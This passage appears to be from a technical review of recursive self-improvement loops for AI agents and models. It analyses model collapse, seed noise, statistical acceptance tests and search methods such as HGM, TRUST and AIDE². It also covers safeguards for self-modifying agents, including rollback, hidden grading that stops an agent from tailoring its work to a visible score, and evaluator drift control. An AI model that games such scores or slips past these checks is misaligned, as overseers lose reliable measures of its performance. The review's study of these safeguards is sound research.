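The average fell in every round of all six runs, which would be very unlikely to happen by chance. The total losses were small, at 0.9 to 2.2 points. Perplexity was worse than at the start in 17 of the 18 retrained models. The exception was the 13B model after one round with no opening tokens.

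Nakamura and colleagues also trained the starting models on a billion tokens of real text. With the text mix from OLMo-2's second training stage, the 7B model's average rose to 60.6 and the 13B model's stayed at 65.3. With the first-stage mix, the 7B model averaged 66.3 and the 13B model 65.1. The 7B model's 6.4-point gain with the first-stage mix is surprisingly large, since the model had already trained on the corpus this text came from, and the result needs to be replicated. Real text caused almost no loss in any of the four cases, so the training settings alone don't explain the decline.

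Filtering the generated text didn't produce a gain either. The researchers sorted it into three groups by perplexity and trained the 7B model for one round on each. The best result was an average score of 59.9, the same as at the start. Their measure of the text's variety didn't track the scores. The text's quality did get worse over the rounds. GPT-4o preferred real text to the 7B model's unprompted text in 86% of comparisons in round 1 and 98% in round 3.

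### What the successful loops add

Nakamura and colleagues conclude that successful self-improvement probably comes more from procedures designed by people, which bring in outside intelligence, than from the model itself. *The Self-Improvement Paradox* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes an apparent counterexample called Crescent, in which a model writes mathematics questions, removes near-duplicates, answers each question several times and trains on the majority answers. The model's mathematical reasoning improves and its general performance holds up, without outside examples or graders.

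People still wrote Crescent's prompt and chose its rules for voting and for removing duplicates, so Crescent fits the explanation by Nakamura and colleagues. But people design every loop, so that explanation is hard to refute. R-Zero's large gains in round 1 also show that voting can work for a while. A more useful question is what new information enters the loop in each round.

*Think, Prune, Train, Improve* (2025) describes repeatedly training a model on its own solutions after checking them against correct answers and removing the incorrect ones. This method raised the first-attempt accuracy of Gemma-2B, a small model, from 41.9% to 57.6%. However, the experiments with Mistral-7B showed that accurate grading doesn't preserve variety.

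New data can also help. *RemoteZero* (2026), a system that answers questions about satellite and aerial images, was levelling off after six rounds on a fixed set of questions. It kept improving when the researchers doubled the accumulated data at each step.

*The Frontier Must Grow* (Schröder, 2026) combined new problems with an outside check. Qwen3-4B wrote short Lua programs and tried four times to predict what each would print. Programs it got wrong at least once went into the training set, along with the correct output obtained by running them. Each round trained a fresh copy of the original model on all the programs collected so far, first 300, then 900, then 2,100. An error in one round's weights therefore couldn't pass directly into the next model, although it could affect which programs entered the training set.

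On a new exam of 2,340 programs, average accuracy over four separate runs rose from 8.3% to 8.7% after round 1, then to 13.8% and 16.7% after the next two rounds. An older exam had shown a large gain even in round 1, but it contained only programs that the original model had failed. Some of those failures were due to chance, so almost any retrained model would have looked better on them.

Most of the improvement didn't require multiple rounds. When the original model wrote and selected 2,100 programs and a copy trained on them once, accuracy reached 14.6%, 2.1 points less than after three rounds. The 95% interval for that difference is −0.2 to 4.6 points, and the three rounds also used 57% more training steps. So the experiment shows that a model can learn from its own problems when a program supplies the answers, but not that each improved model was better at producing training data. The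 training improved only answers given without reasoning first. When given time to reason, the original model scored at least 47.3%.

An earlier version of the experiment kept training the same weights from round to round. All four of its runs improved in the first two rounds, but in the third, one stopped improving and one got worse. Schröder then changed several things at once, so restarting from the original weights may not be what fixed the problem.

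### Variation from training seeds

Training involves random choices, such as the order of the examples, so two models trained on the same data with different seeds end up with different weights and skills. Testing one of them repeatedly averages out the randomness in its answers but can't show how the other would have scored.

Schröder's experiment separates the two effects. The exam ran at temperature zero on a fixed setup, and the original model gave identical results when it took the exam twice, so repeated scoring would have suggested there was no noise. Schröder then retrained the four final models on the same data with new seeds. The average barely moved, from 16.7% to 16.9%, but one retrained model solved 87 programs that its first version had failed and failed 57 that its first version had solved. Under a standard test, the probability of a lead that large between equally good models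 is 0.8%. A loop using that test would have accepted the retrained model as an improvement, although only the seed had changed.

Two of the four retrained models scored 1.3 and 0.6 points higher than their counterparts trained on the same data, and the other two scored 0.3 and 0.9 points lower. This suggests a standard deviation of about 0.7 points between such models, though four pairs give only a rough estimate.

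In general, if training seeds add a standard deviation of t and each scoring run adds s, the average score of k trained models, each tested m times, has a standard error of

√(t²/k + s²/(km))

If t and s are both 1.5 points, testing one model 16 times gives a standard error of 1.55 points, almost all of it from the seed. Training four models and testing each four times lowers the standard error to 0.84 points with the same number of tests, but requires four times as much training.

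If R-Zero's scores had a standard deviation of 0.7 points across seeds, the difference between two rounds would have a standard deviation of about one point. The 4B model's gains of 0.4 and 0.6 points in rounds 2 and 3 could then be chance, but its 2.6-point fall in round 4 probably wouldn't be. However, R-Zero uses reinforcement learning and different tests, so its scores may vary more between seeds. Each round also continues from the last, so an unlucky seed in one round affects the questions and labels in all later rounds.

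## Search and testing rules that protect real gains

The most direct protection against accepting a lucky version is to repeat its test, but this is expensive. In the 60-task example, one pass through the tasks has a run-to-run error of 3.5 points. Suppose a child is truly 3 points better than its parent, and the loop should detect this 80% of the time at the usual two-sided 5% significance level. Each version then needs

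2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × 3.54²/3² ≈ 22 passes

or 1,320 task runs. When Wang and colleagues compared HGM with the DGM and SICA, each whole search had 800. In *Self Improvement via Fast Tree-search*, Fu, Kulanthaivelu and Yamada (2026) put the cost of running 50 programming tasks with o3-mini at $6, so 1,320 runs would cost about $160 per version.

The number of passes required per version falls with the square of the gain. A 10-point gain takes two passes and a one-point gain takes nearly 200, so repetition protects the large early gains with few passes but hardly protects the small later ones.

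But a loop doesn't need this much certainty about every edit. In the earlier example, one proposed edit in five adds 3 points and the other four each subtract 3. The loop makes 20 proposals and tests the parent as often as the child.

| Rule for accepting a child | Task runs | Good edits accepted | Harmful edits accepted | Average change in true score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One pass each, any gain | 2,400 | 73% | 27% | −4.5 |
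| One pass each, gain of at least 6 points | 2,400 | 27% | 4% | +1.6 |
| Four passes each, gain of at least 1.5 points | 9,600 | 73% | 4% | +7.0 |
| 22 passes each, significant gain | 52,800 | 80% | under 0.1% | +9.6 |

Perfect judgement would gain 12 points. The second rule requires more than a bare win, which turns a decline into a small gain without extra testing. The last three rules gain about 0.7, 0.7 and 0.2 points per thousand task runs. If new edits are easy to produce and good ones don't run out, testing many edits moderately works better than testing a few to near-certainty. The right threshold depends on how common good edits are and how much they help, which can only be guessed in a real loop.

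### Getting more from each test

Staged testing saves runs on obviously broken versions. The DGM tests each new version on 10 SWE-bench tasks, then on 50 more if it can still edit code, and on another 140 if it scores above 40% and ranks among the top two. Zhang and colleagues chose the 40% threshold after seeing how noisy the scores were in preliminary runs. In the main run, 39 of the 80 new versions could no longer edit code, so the first two stages took about 2,850 task runs instead of 4,800.

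The later stages don't remove all the luck from the earlier ones. Suppose a version with a true score of 40% gets 48% on the first 60 tasks and 40% on the next 140. Its combined score is 42.4%, still 2.4 points too high. Scoring it on only the 140 new tasks would remove the bias but make the score slightly noisier.

If the loop has stored the parent's results, it can compare parent and child task by task without extra runs. But those results include the luck that helped the parent win. To correct for this, the loop can test each newly accepted version once more and discard its winning score. This adds 60 task runs for each accepted version and none for rejected proposals. The new score still has some error, and that same error affects every comparison until the next version is accepted.

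Held-out tasks can show that a gain was false, but they can't stop a loop from accepting it, because tasks used to accept or reject versions are no longer held out. *The Red Queen Gödel Machine* describes a search that divides every dataset into three parts. The meta agent can see results from the training part, the search uses scores on the validation part to choose versions, and the researchers use the test part only after the search. Setting tasks aside leaves fewer for choosing versions, and setting aside half makes the scores used for selection about 1.4 times as noisy.

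### HGM's search

The DGM and SICA test each new version as soon as they have made it. HGM treats making a version and running a task as separate actions, and decides after each one what to do next:

1. It counts the tasks that each version has passed and failed, and adds up these counts over the version's clade.
2. If the number of versions is at most N^0.6, where N is the number of task runs so far, it makes a new version. Otherwise it runs another task.
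3. To choose a parent, it draws a random number for every version from the distribution Beta(τ(1 + S), τ(1 + F)), where S and F are the passes and failures in the version's clade. The version with the highest number becomes the parent.
4. To choose a version to test, it makes the same kind of draw using each version's own passes and failures. The winner gets one task that it hasn't tried yet.
5. When the budget runs out, it returns the version with the highest value at a low percentile of Beta(1 + s, 1 + f), where s and f are the version's own passes and failures.

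Steps 3 and 4 use Thompson sampling, which picks each option about as often as that option is likely to be the best, given the results so far. The Beta distribution describes how plausible each success rate is. With τ = 1, a clade with 30 passes and 20 failures produces draws mostly between 46% and 73%. A clade with 3 passes and 2 failures has the same success rate, but its draws range from about 22% to 88%, so its draw is higher than the first clade's nearly half the time and it still gets picked often. A clade with 20 passes and 30 failures would draw higher than the first only about 2% of the time. HGM raises τ as the budget runs down, which makes the draws less random.

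Pooling results across a clade gives HGM a usable signal from very few tests per version. With 800 task runs and about 55 versions, each version gets about 15 runs on average, and a score of around 50% has a standard error of 13 points. A clade of ten such versions has 150 results and a standard error of about 4 points. The clade's average is more reliable than a single version's score, but it is less informative about any one version in the clade.

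The percentile in step 5 makes HGM less likely to choose a version that got lucky on a few tasks. Wang and colleagues give its setting as ε = 1, which presumably means the first percentile, since the hundredth would be 100% for every version. A version that passed 4 tasks out of 4 gets 40%, and one that passed 34 out of 60 gets 42%, so HGM would return the second. The rule doesn't help when all the finalists took the same number of tests, because it then picks the highest score.

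This flexibility makes HGM's scores somewhat harder to compare. HGM draws tasks at random, so two versions may be tested on different ones. Fu and colleagues found that versions given easier tasks often scored high by chance. Running many tests in parallel makes this worse, because easy tasks tend to finish first. Wang and colleagues saw many agents pass their first ten tasks, after which their scores dropped quickly. The bias had almost disappeared after 50 tasks, which is more than three times as many as an average version gets in an 800-run search.

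| | Start | SICA | DGM | HGM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, 60 tasks | 40.0% | 50.0% | 53.3% | 56.7% |
| Polyglot | 20.3% | 25.4% | 27.1% | 30.5% |
| CPU hours, SWE-bench | – | did not finish | 1,231 | 517 |
| CPU hours, Polyglot | – | 572 | 2,385 | 347 |

HGM beat the DGM by only two tasks on SWE-bench, which could easily be luck. The Polyglot percentages match 12, 15, 16 and 18 passes out of 59, so HGM's lead there would also be two tasks. Even a precise comparison of the final agents would be weak evidence about the methods, because another search by the same method could produce a better or worse agent. The saving in computing time is much larger, though part of it comes from running tests in parallel.

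The larger run on all 500 SWE-bench Verified tasks gives stronger evidence. Its gain of 8.2 points (41 tasks) is about 2.6 binomial standard errors. The budget of 8,000 task runs could test at most 16 versions on every task, and chance alone would put the best of 16 equally good versions only two or three points ahead. So the agent did get better at those tasks. It gained less on unseen SWE-bench Lite tasks, so the size of its general improvement is uncertain. On those tasks, the human-designed SWE-agent solved only one fewer than HGM's agent when both used the same model.

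### Undoing changes later

A loop can also let a change take effect and undo it later if rewards don't improve, as the Success-Story Algorithm does. When several changes are in effect, the reward rate since each one must be higher than the rate since the change before it.

Suppose a program earns 100 units of reward in its first 100 hours, makes change A, earns 150 in the next 100 hours, makes change B, and earns 120 in the 100 hours after that. At hour 300, the program has averaged 1.23 units per hour since the start, 1.35 since A and 1.20 since B. The algorithm keeps A and undoes B, even though the program earned more per hour after B than it did before A.

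This rule needs no separate tests because it uses the reward from ordinary work as evidence. But that evidence can be noisy. If chance moves each 100-hour total by about 20 units, a change that truly adds 10 units has a 36% chance of failing its first check. Restoring the old code also can't undo what the program did while a harmful change was in effect.

*A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026) lists rollback, held-out evaluation and regression testing among the safeguards for self-modifying agents. Regression testing checks whether a new version has got worse. *AgentAssay* (2026) describes a regression test for agents that stops as soon as the evidence is strong enough, since a single trial can cost up to a dollar. Passing a small regression test is weak evidence that performance hasn't fallen. Running the old and new versions once each through the 60 tasks would detect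 a true 3-point fall only about 9% of the time at the 5% significance level.

### Statistical acceptance tests

Ordinary significance tests become unreliable when a loop checks after every task and stops at the first significant result, because it will find one far more than 5% of the time even if the edit has no effect. PACE, the acceptance test by ZayxShawn, avoids this with a betting game. Parent and child attempt the same tasks, and only tasks that exactly one of them passes count. The stake starts at 1. Each task that only the child passes multiplies it by 1.5, and each that only the parent passes halves it. The loop accepts the child if the stake reaches 20.

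If the two versions are equally good, the bet is fair and the stake stays at 1 on average. Ville's inequality then limits the chance of the stake ever reaching 20 to at most 1 in 20, however often the loop looks. Eight wins and no losses are enough to reach 20, since 1.5⁸ is 25.6. With three losses, the child needs 13 wins.

In the experiment with a deliberately harmful instruction in the prompt, PACE accepted the removal of that instruction in every run and accepted no other change. It also used about 18% fewer task runs than the rule that accepts any gain, because it could stop early. With the 3B model, accuracy rose by an average of 74 points with PACE, compared with 54 under the simpler rule, but five runs of each are too few to show that the difference is real. The clearer benefit was consistency, as the standard deviation between runs was 4 points with PACE and 30 without it.

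Those gains were very large, and the test is much less likely to accept small ones. Even eight wins and no losses on 40 problems is a 20-point gain. Suppose a child is 3 points better in the 60-task example because it solves each of the 18 uncertain tasks 60% of the time instead of 50%. It then wins 60% of the tasks on which the versions disagree. But at PACE's usual bet, the stake tends to grow only if the child wins more than 63% of them, so this child has less than an even chance of ever being accepted, however long the test runs. A smaller bet would fix that, but the test would typically need about 17 passes through the tasks, not many fewer than the fixed test's 22.

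PACE's 5% limit applies to each edit separately, so a run that tests 80 useless edits could accept up to four on average. *Statistical Gödel Machines* (Wu, Yin and colleagues, 2025) limits the chance of accepting even one useless edit over the whole run by making all the tests share a single error budget. If 80 tests split a 5% budget equally, each gets 0.0625%, and the stake in PACE's game would have to reach 1,600 instead of 20. That would take 19 straight wins instead of eight.

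Gao, Qi and Cui (2026), in *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement with Statistical Guarantees*, take a middle course with a method called TRUST. It limits the expected share of accepted edits that are harmful, which allows a loop with many good edits to make a few mistakes. In a simplified version, the significance level for the next test is

α = (q/T) × (R + 1)

where q is the limit, T the number of rounds and R the number of edits accepted so far. With a limit of 10% over 20 rounds, the first edit needs a stake of 200. After three acceptances, the next needs only 50. In the full method, a language model also looks at each edit before the test and can give promising ones a larger part of the budget.

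TRUST can also be set to allow a small loss. It then requires evidence that the child isn't worse than its parent by more than a chosen margin, which is easier to get than evidence of an improvement. The margin applies to each edit, so losses can add up. With a margin of one point, ten accepted edits could in principle lower performance by almost ten points without breaking the guarantee. Another setting requires stronger evidence when earlier rounds have already used the same tasks. The guarantee holds only if this correction is large enough to offset the bias from reuse, which is unknown in practice.

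Gao and colleagues tested TRUST with two language models on two sets of reading questions and one of programming problems. Under the accept-any-gain rule, 45.6% of accepted edits lowered the true score, compared with 2.8% under TRUST. The average largest drop from a previous peak shrank from 5.0 points to 0.05. TRUST also had the highest average final gain, 24.8 points, ahead of both earlier statistical tests.

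ZayxShawn had found error control across rounds too cautious, because one such method sometimes rejected the genuine improvement. The two findings are compatible, because controlling errors across rounds doesn't have to make a test as strict as dividing a fixed 5% error allowance among the rounds does. TRUST relaxes its threshold after each success and can accept edits that it hasn't shown to be improvements.

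### Better edits and cheaper filters

A loop also goes wrong less often if more of its proposals are good. In the 20-proposal example, raising the share of good edits from one in five to two in five turns the simplest rule's 4.5-point loss into a 7.5-point gain, with no extra testing.

*Mendel Gödel Machine* (MGM; Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tries to protect real gains by giving the editing agent more evidence. The Huxley-Gödel Machine (HGM) shows the agent one failed task at a time. MGM can also show it one version's attempts at two tasks, to separate a recurring weakness from a one-off failure, or compare attempts at the same task from two lineages. These records already exist, so the comparisons need no extra task runs.

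HGM and MGM started from the same agents, with 200 task runs each. On 60 SWE-bench tasks, HGM rose from 68.3% to 73.3% and MGM to 78.3%, a difference of three tasks. On Polyglot, HGM rose from 50.8% to 77.9% and MGM to 93.2%. That gap is too large to dismiss as scoring noise, but it could reflect a lucky search. MGM without its comparisons across lineages scored 74.6%, below HGM, which has neither of MGM's two kinds of comparison. MGM's components might interact in some odd way, but variation between searches is a simpler explanation.

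Liu and colleagues also tested the agents from the Polyglot search on SWE-bench Pro, a harder set of software repairs. HGM's agent scored 13.3%, below the 16.7% of the agent it started from, while MGM's scored 26.7%. If the subset has 60 tasks, HGM's agent solved only two fewer than its starting agent, which is weak evidence of a real loss. Still, a gain of 27 points on one benchmark may not carry over to another.

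The fast tree search by Fu and colleagues, called SIFT, uses a language model as a judge to filter versions before the expensive tests. The judge reads the code of two versions and picks the better one, without seeing any tasks or results. SIFT turns these choices into a strength θ for each version, using the Bradley–Terry model, in which version i beats version j with probability

θᵢ/(θᵢ + θⱼ)

A version with a strength of 3 should beat one with a strength of 1 in 75% of comparisons. Ten comparisons cost about $0.44, compared with $6 for a 50-task test. SIFT chooses parents by combining the judge's ranking with their ranking on the tasks, and favours those it hasn't used often.

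On Terminal-Bench, Fu and colleagues retested the versions that had looked best.

| Version | Score during the search | Average of three full tests |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 14 of 50 | 26.0 of 89 |
| Highest scorer, search with judge | 19 of 50 | 25.0 of 89 |
| Highest scorer, search without judge | 19 of 50 | 26.0 of 89 |
| Judge's favourite | 18 of 50 | 32.7 of 89 |

Both top scorers had gained ten points during the search and lost them all in the retest, while the judge's top choice kept its lead. The judge had found that the highest scorer's main new feature, a procedure for checking its own answers, was off by default. Across 20 versions from that search, the judge's ranking correlated at 0.72 with their ranking on the full benchmark.

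This comparison covers only one search with a judge and one without. The judge was also a stronger model than the one doing the tasks, so some of the skill came from outside the loop. A weaker judge ranked the versions about as well overall but ordered its top five no better than chance. A judge can therefore help decide which versions to test, but using it instead of testing is risky.

Darzi and colleagues use a simpler filter that scores an edit before running it. A linear formula predicts the child's score from its parent's score and eight numbers that summarise the text of the edit. Each search first tests 96 sample edits to fit the formula. It then generates eight edits per step and tests only the one with the highest predicted score.

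The predictions were weak, with rank correlations of 0.18 to 0.34 between predicted and measured scores. Even so, with the same number of task runs, the final agents averaged 0.1 to 2.7 points higher than HGM's on held-out tasks in all four combinations of model and benchmark. The 95% interval for one 1.9-point lead runs from −0.9 to 4.7, so the advantage may be small or absent. On Polyglot, testing the sample edits needed to fit the formula used two-thirds of the budget.

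### Protecting the score itself

Repeating a test doesn't help if the scorer is wrong, and some tasks have no fixed answers to score against. The Red Queen Gödel Machine uses AI evaluators and improves them along with the agents they grade. To stop them from drifting, it replaces an evaluator only at set checkpoints, and only if a challenger does better on a fixed set of examples with known answers. It compares the two at the fifth percentile, much as HGM chooses its final agent, and keeps the old evaluator if they tie. If the scores on that set can be off by up to η, a replacement can still be up to 2η worse than the evaluator it replaces.

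After replacing an evaluator, the system deletes every score that depended on the old one. An agent's score can therefore drop at a checkpoint even though its code hasn't changed. A plot that connected scores across checkpoints would show a fall in performance when only the grading had become stricter.

On DeepSWE, a software benchmark, the final agent passed 82.1% of held-out tasks, and HGM-H passed 75.0%. HGM-H combines HGM's search with an editable meta agent and fixed evaluators. The percentages match 92 and 84 tasks out of 112. The gap is about 1.3 binomial standard errors, so it's promising but not conclusive.

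AIDE² shows a research agent a public score while it works on a task, then grades the agent's chosen solution on private data. The loop averages these hidden grades over several runs of each task and keeps a rewrite of the agent only if the average beats the best so far. An agent therefore can't win by tailoring its solution to the public score, but selection bias remains because the loop still picks the highest of many hidden grades. Srikanth and colleagues warn that a single noisy comparison can derail the rest of the search, because the falsely accepted version becomes the base for every later rewrite.

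The agent that AIDE² produced has its own safeguard against lucky scores. It subtracts a penalty from each candidate solution's score based on how far that score is from the median of the top candidates. But the penalty never changes the order of the candidates. When Srikanth and colleagues replayed the held-out runs, they found that it had not altered any choice.

A hidden grade for research tasks doesn't directly protect an agent's skill at self-improvement. Srikanth and colleagues tested this skill by having the evolved agent from step 47 do the rewriting in three new runs and the human-designed agent do it in three others. All six runs started from the same agent and lasted 50 steps. The final grades averaged 0.780 with the evolved agent rewriting and 0.782 with the human-designed one. The evolved agent therefore had no obvious weakness as a rewriter, but three runs each are too few to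 show whether it was better or worse.

### What strict acceptance discards

A strict test rejects unfinished improvements along with useless versions. Further testing of the promising but buggy editing tool in the earlier example would only make its rejection more certain. AIDE² rejected 92 of 99 proposals in its main run, and it never builds on a rejected one. Some of them may have needed only one repair to produce a gain, but nobody has continued those branches to find out.

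The conflict is strongest in a loop that keeps only one version, because accepting a new version means both building on it and relying on it. Keeping an archive separates these decisions. The DGM and HGM can build on low-scoring versions, so they need to be strict only when choosing which version to return. A loop could also run a test like TRUST on only the few finalists, where 22 passes per version may be practical.

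An archive also has drawbacks. Every child of a poor version uses part of the budget, and most poor versions are dead ends. A program that earns its reward while it modifies itself, like those under the Success-Story Algorithm, also loses reward whenever it explores a worse version. For such a program, or for an agent that people already rely on, missing an improvement may well do less harm than a fall in performance. A temporary fall uses only computing time when the search runs on test tasks that nobody depends on.

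Keeping more versions helps only if later scores can show which were worth keeping. *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (Zhou, 2026) describes a loop that keeps a varied pool of versions instead of only the top scorer. Before each round, the model picks an earlier version to build on and writes down what improvement it expects and what result would prove it wrong. The scaffolds improved by 15 to 39 points on four text-based games of moderate difficulty. The loop made no progress on NetHack, which was too hard for the model and gave it little useful feedback.
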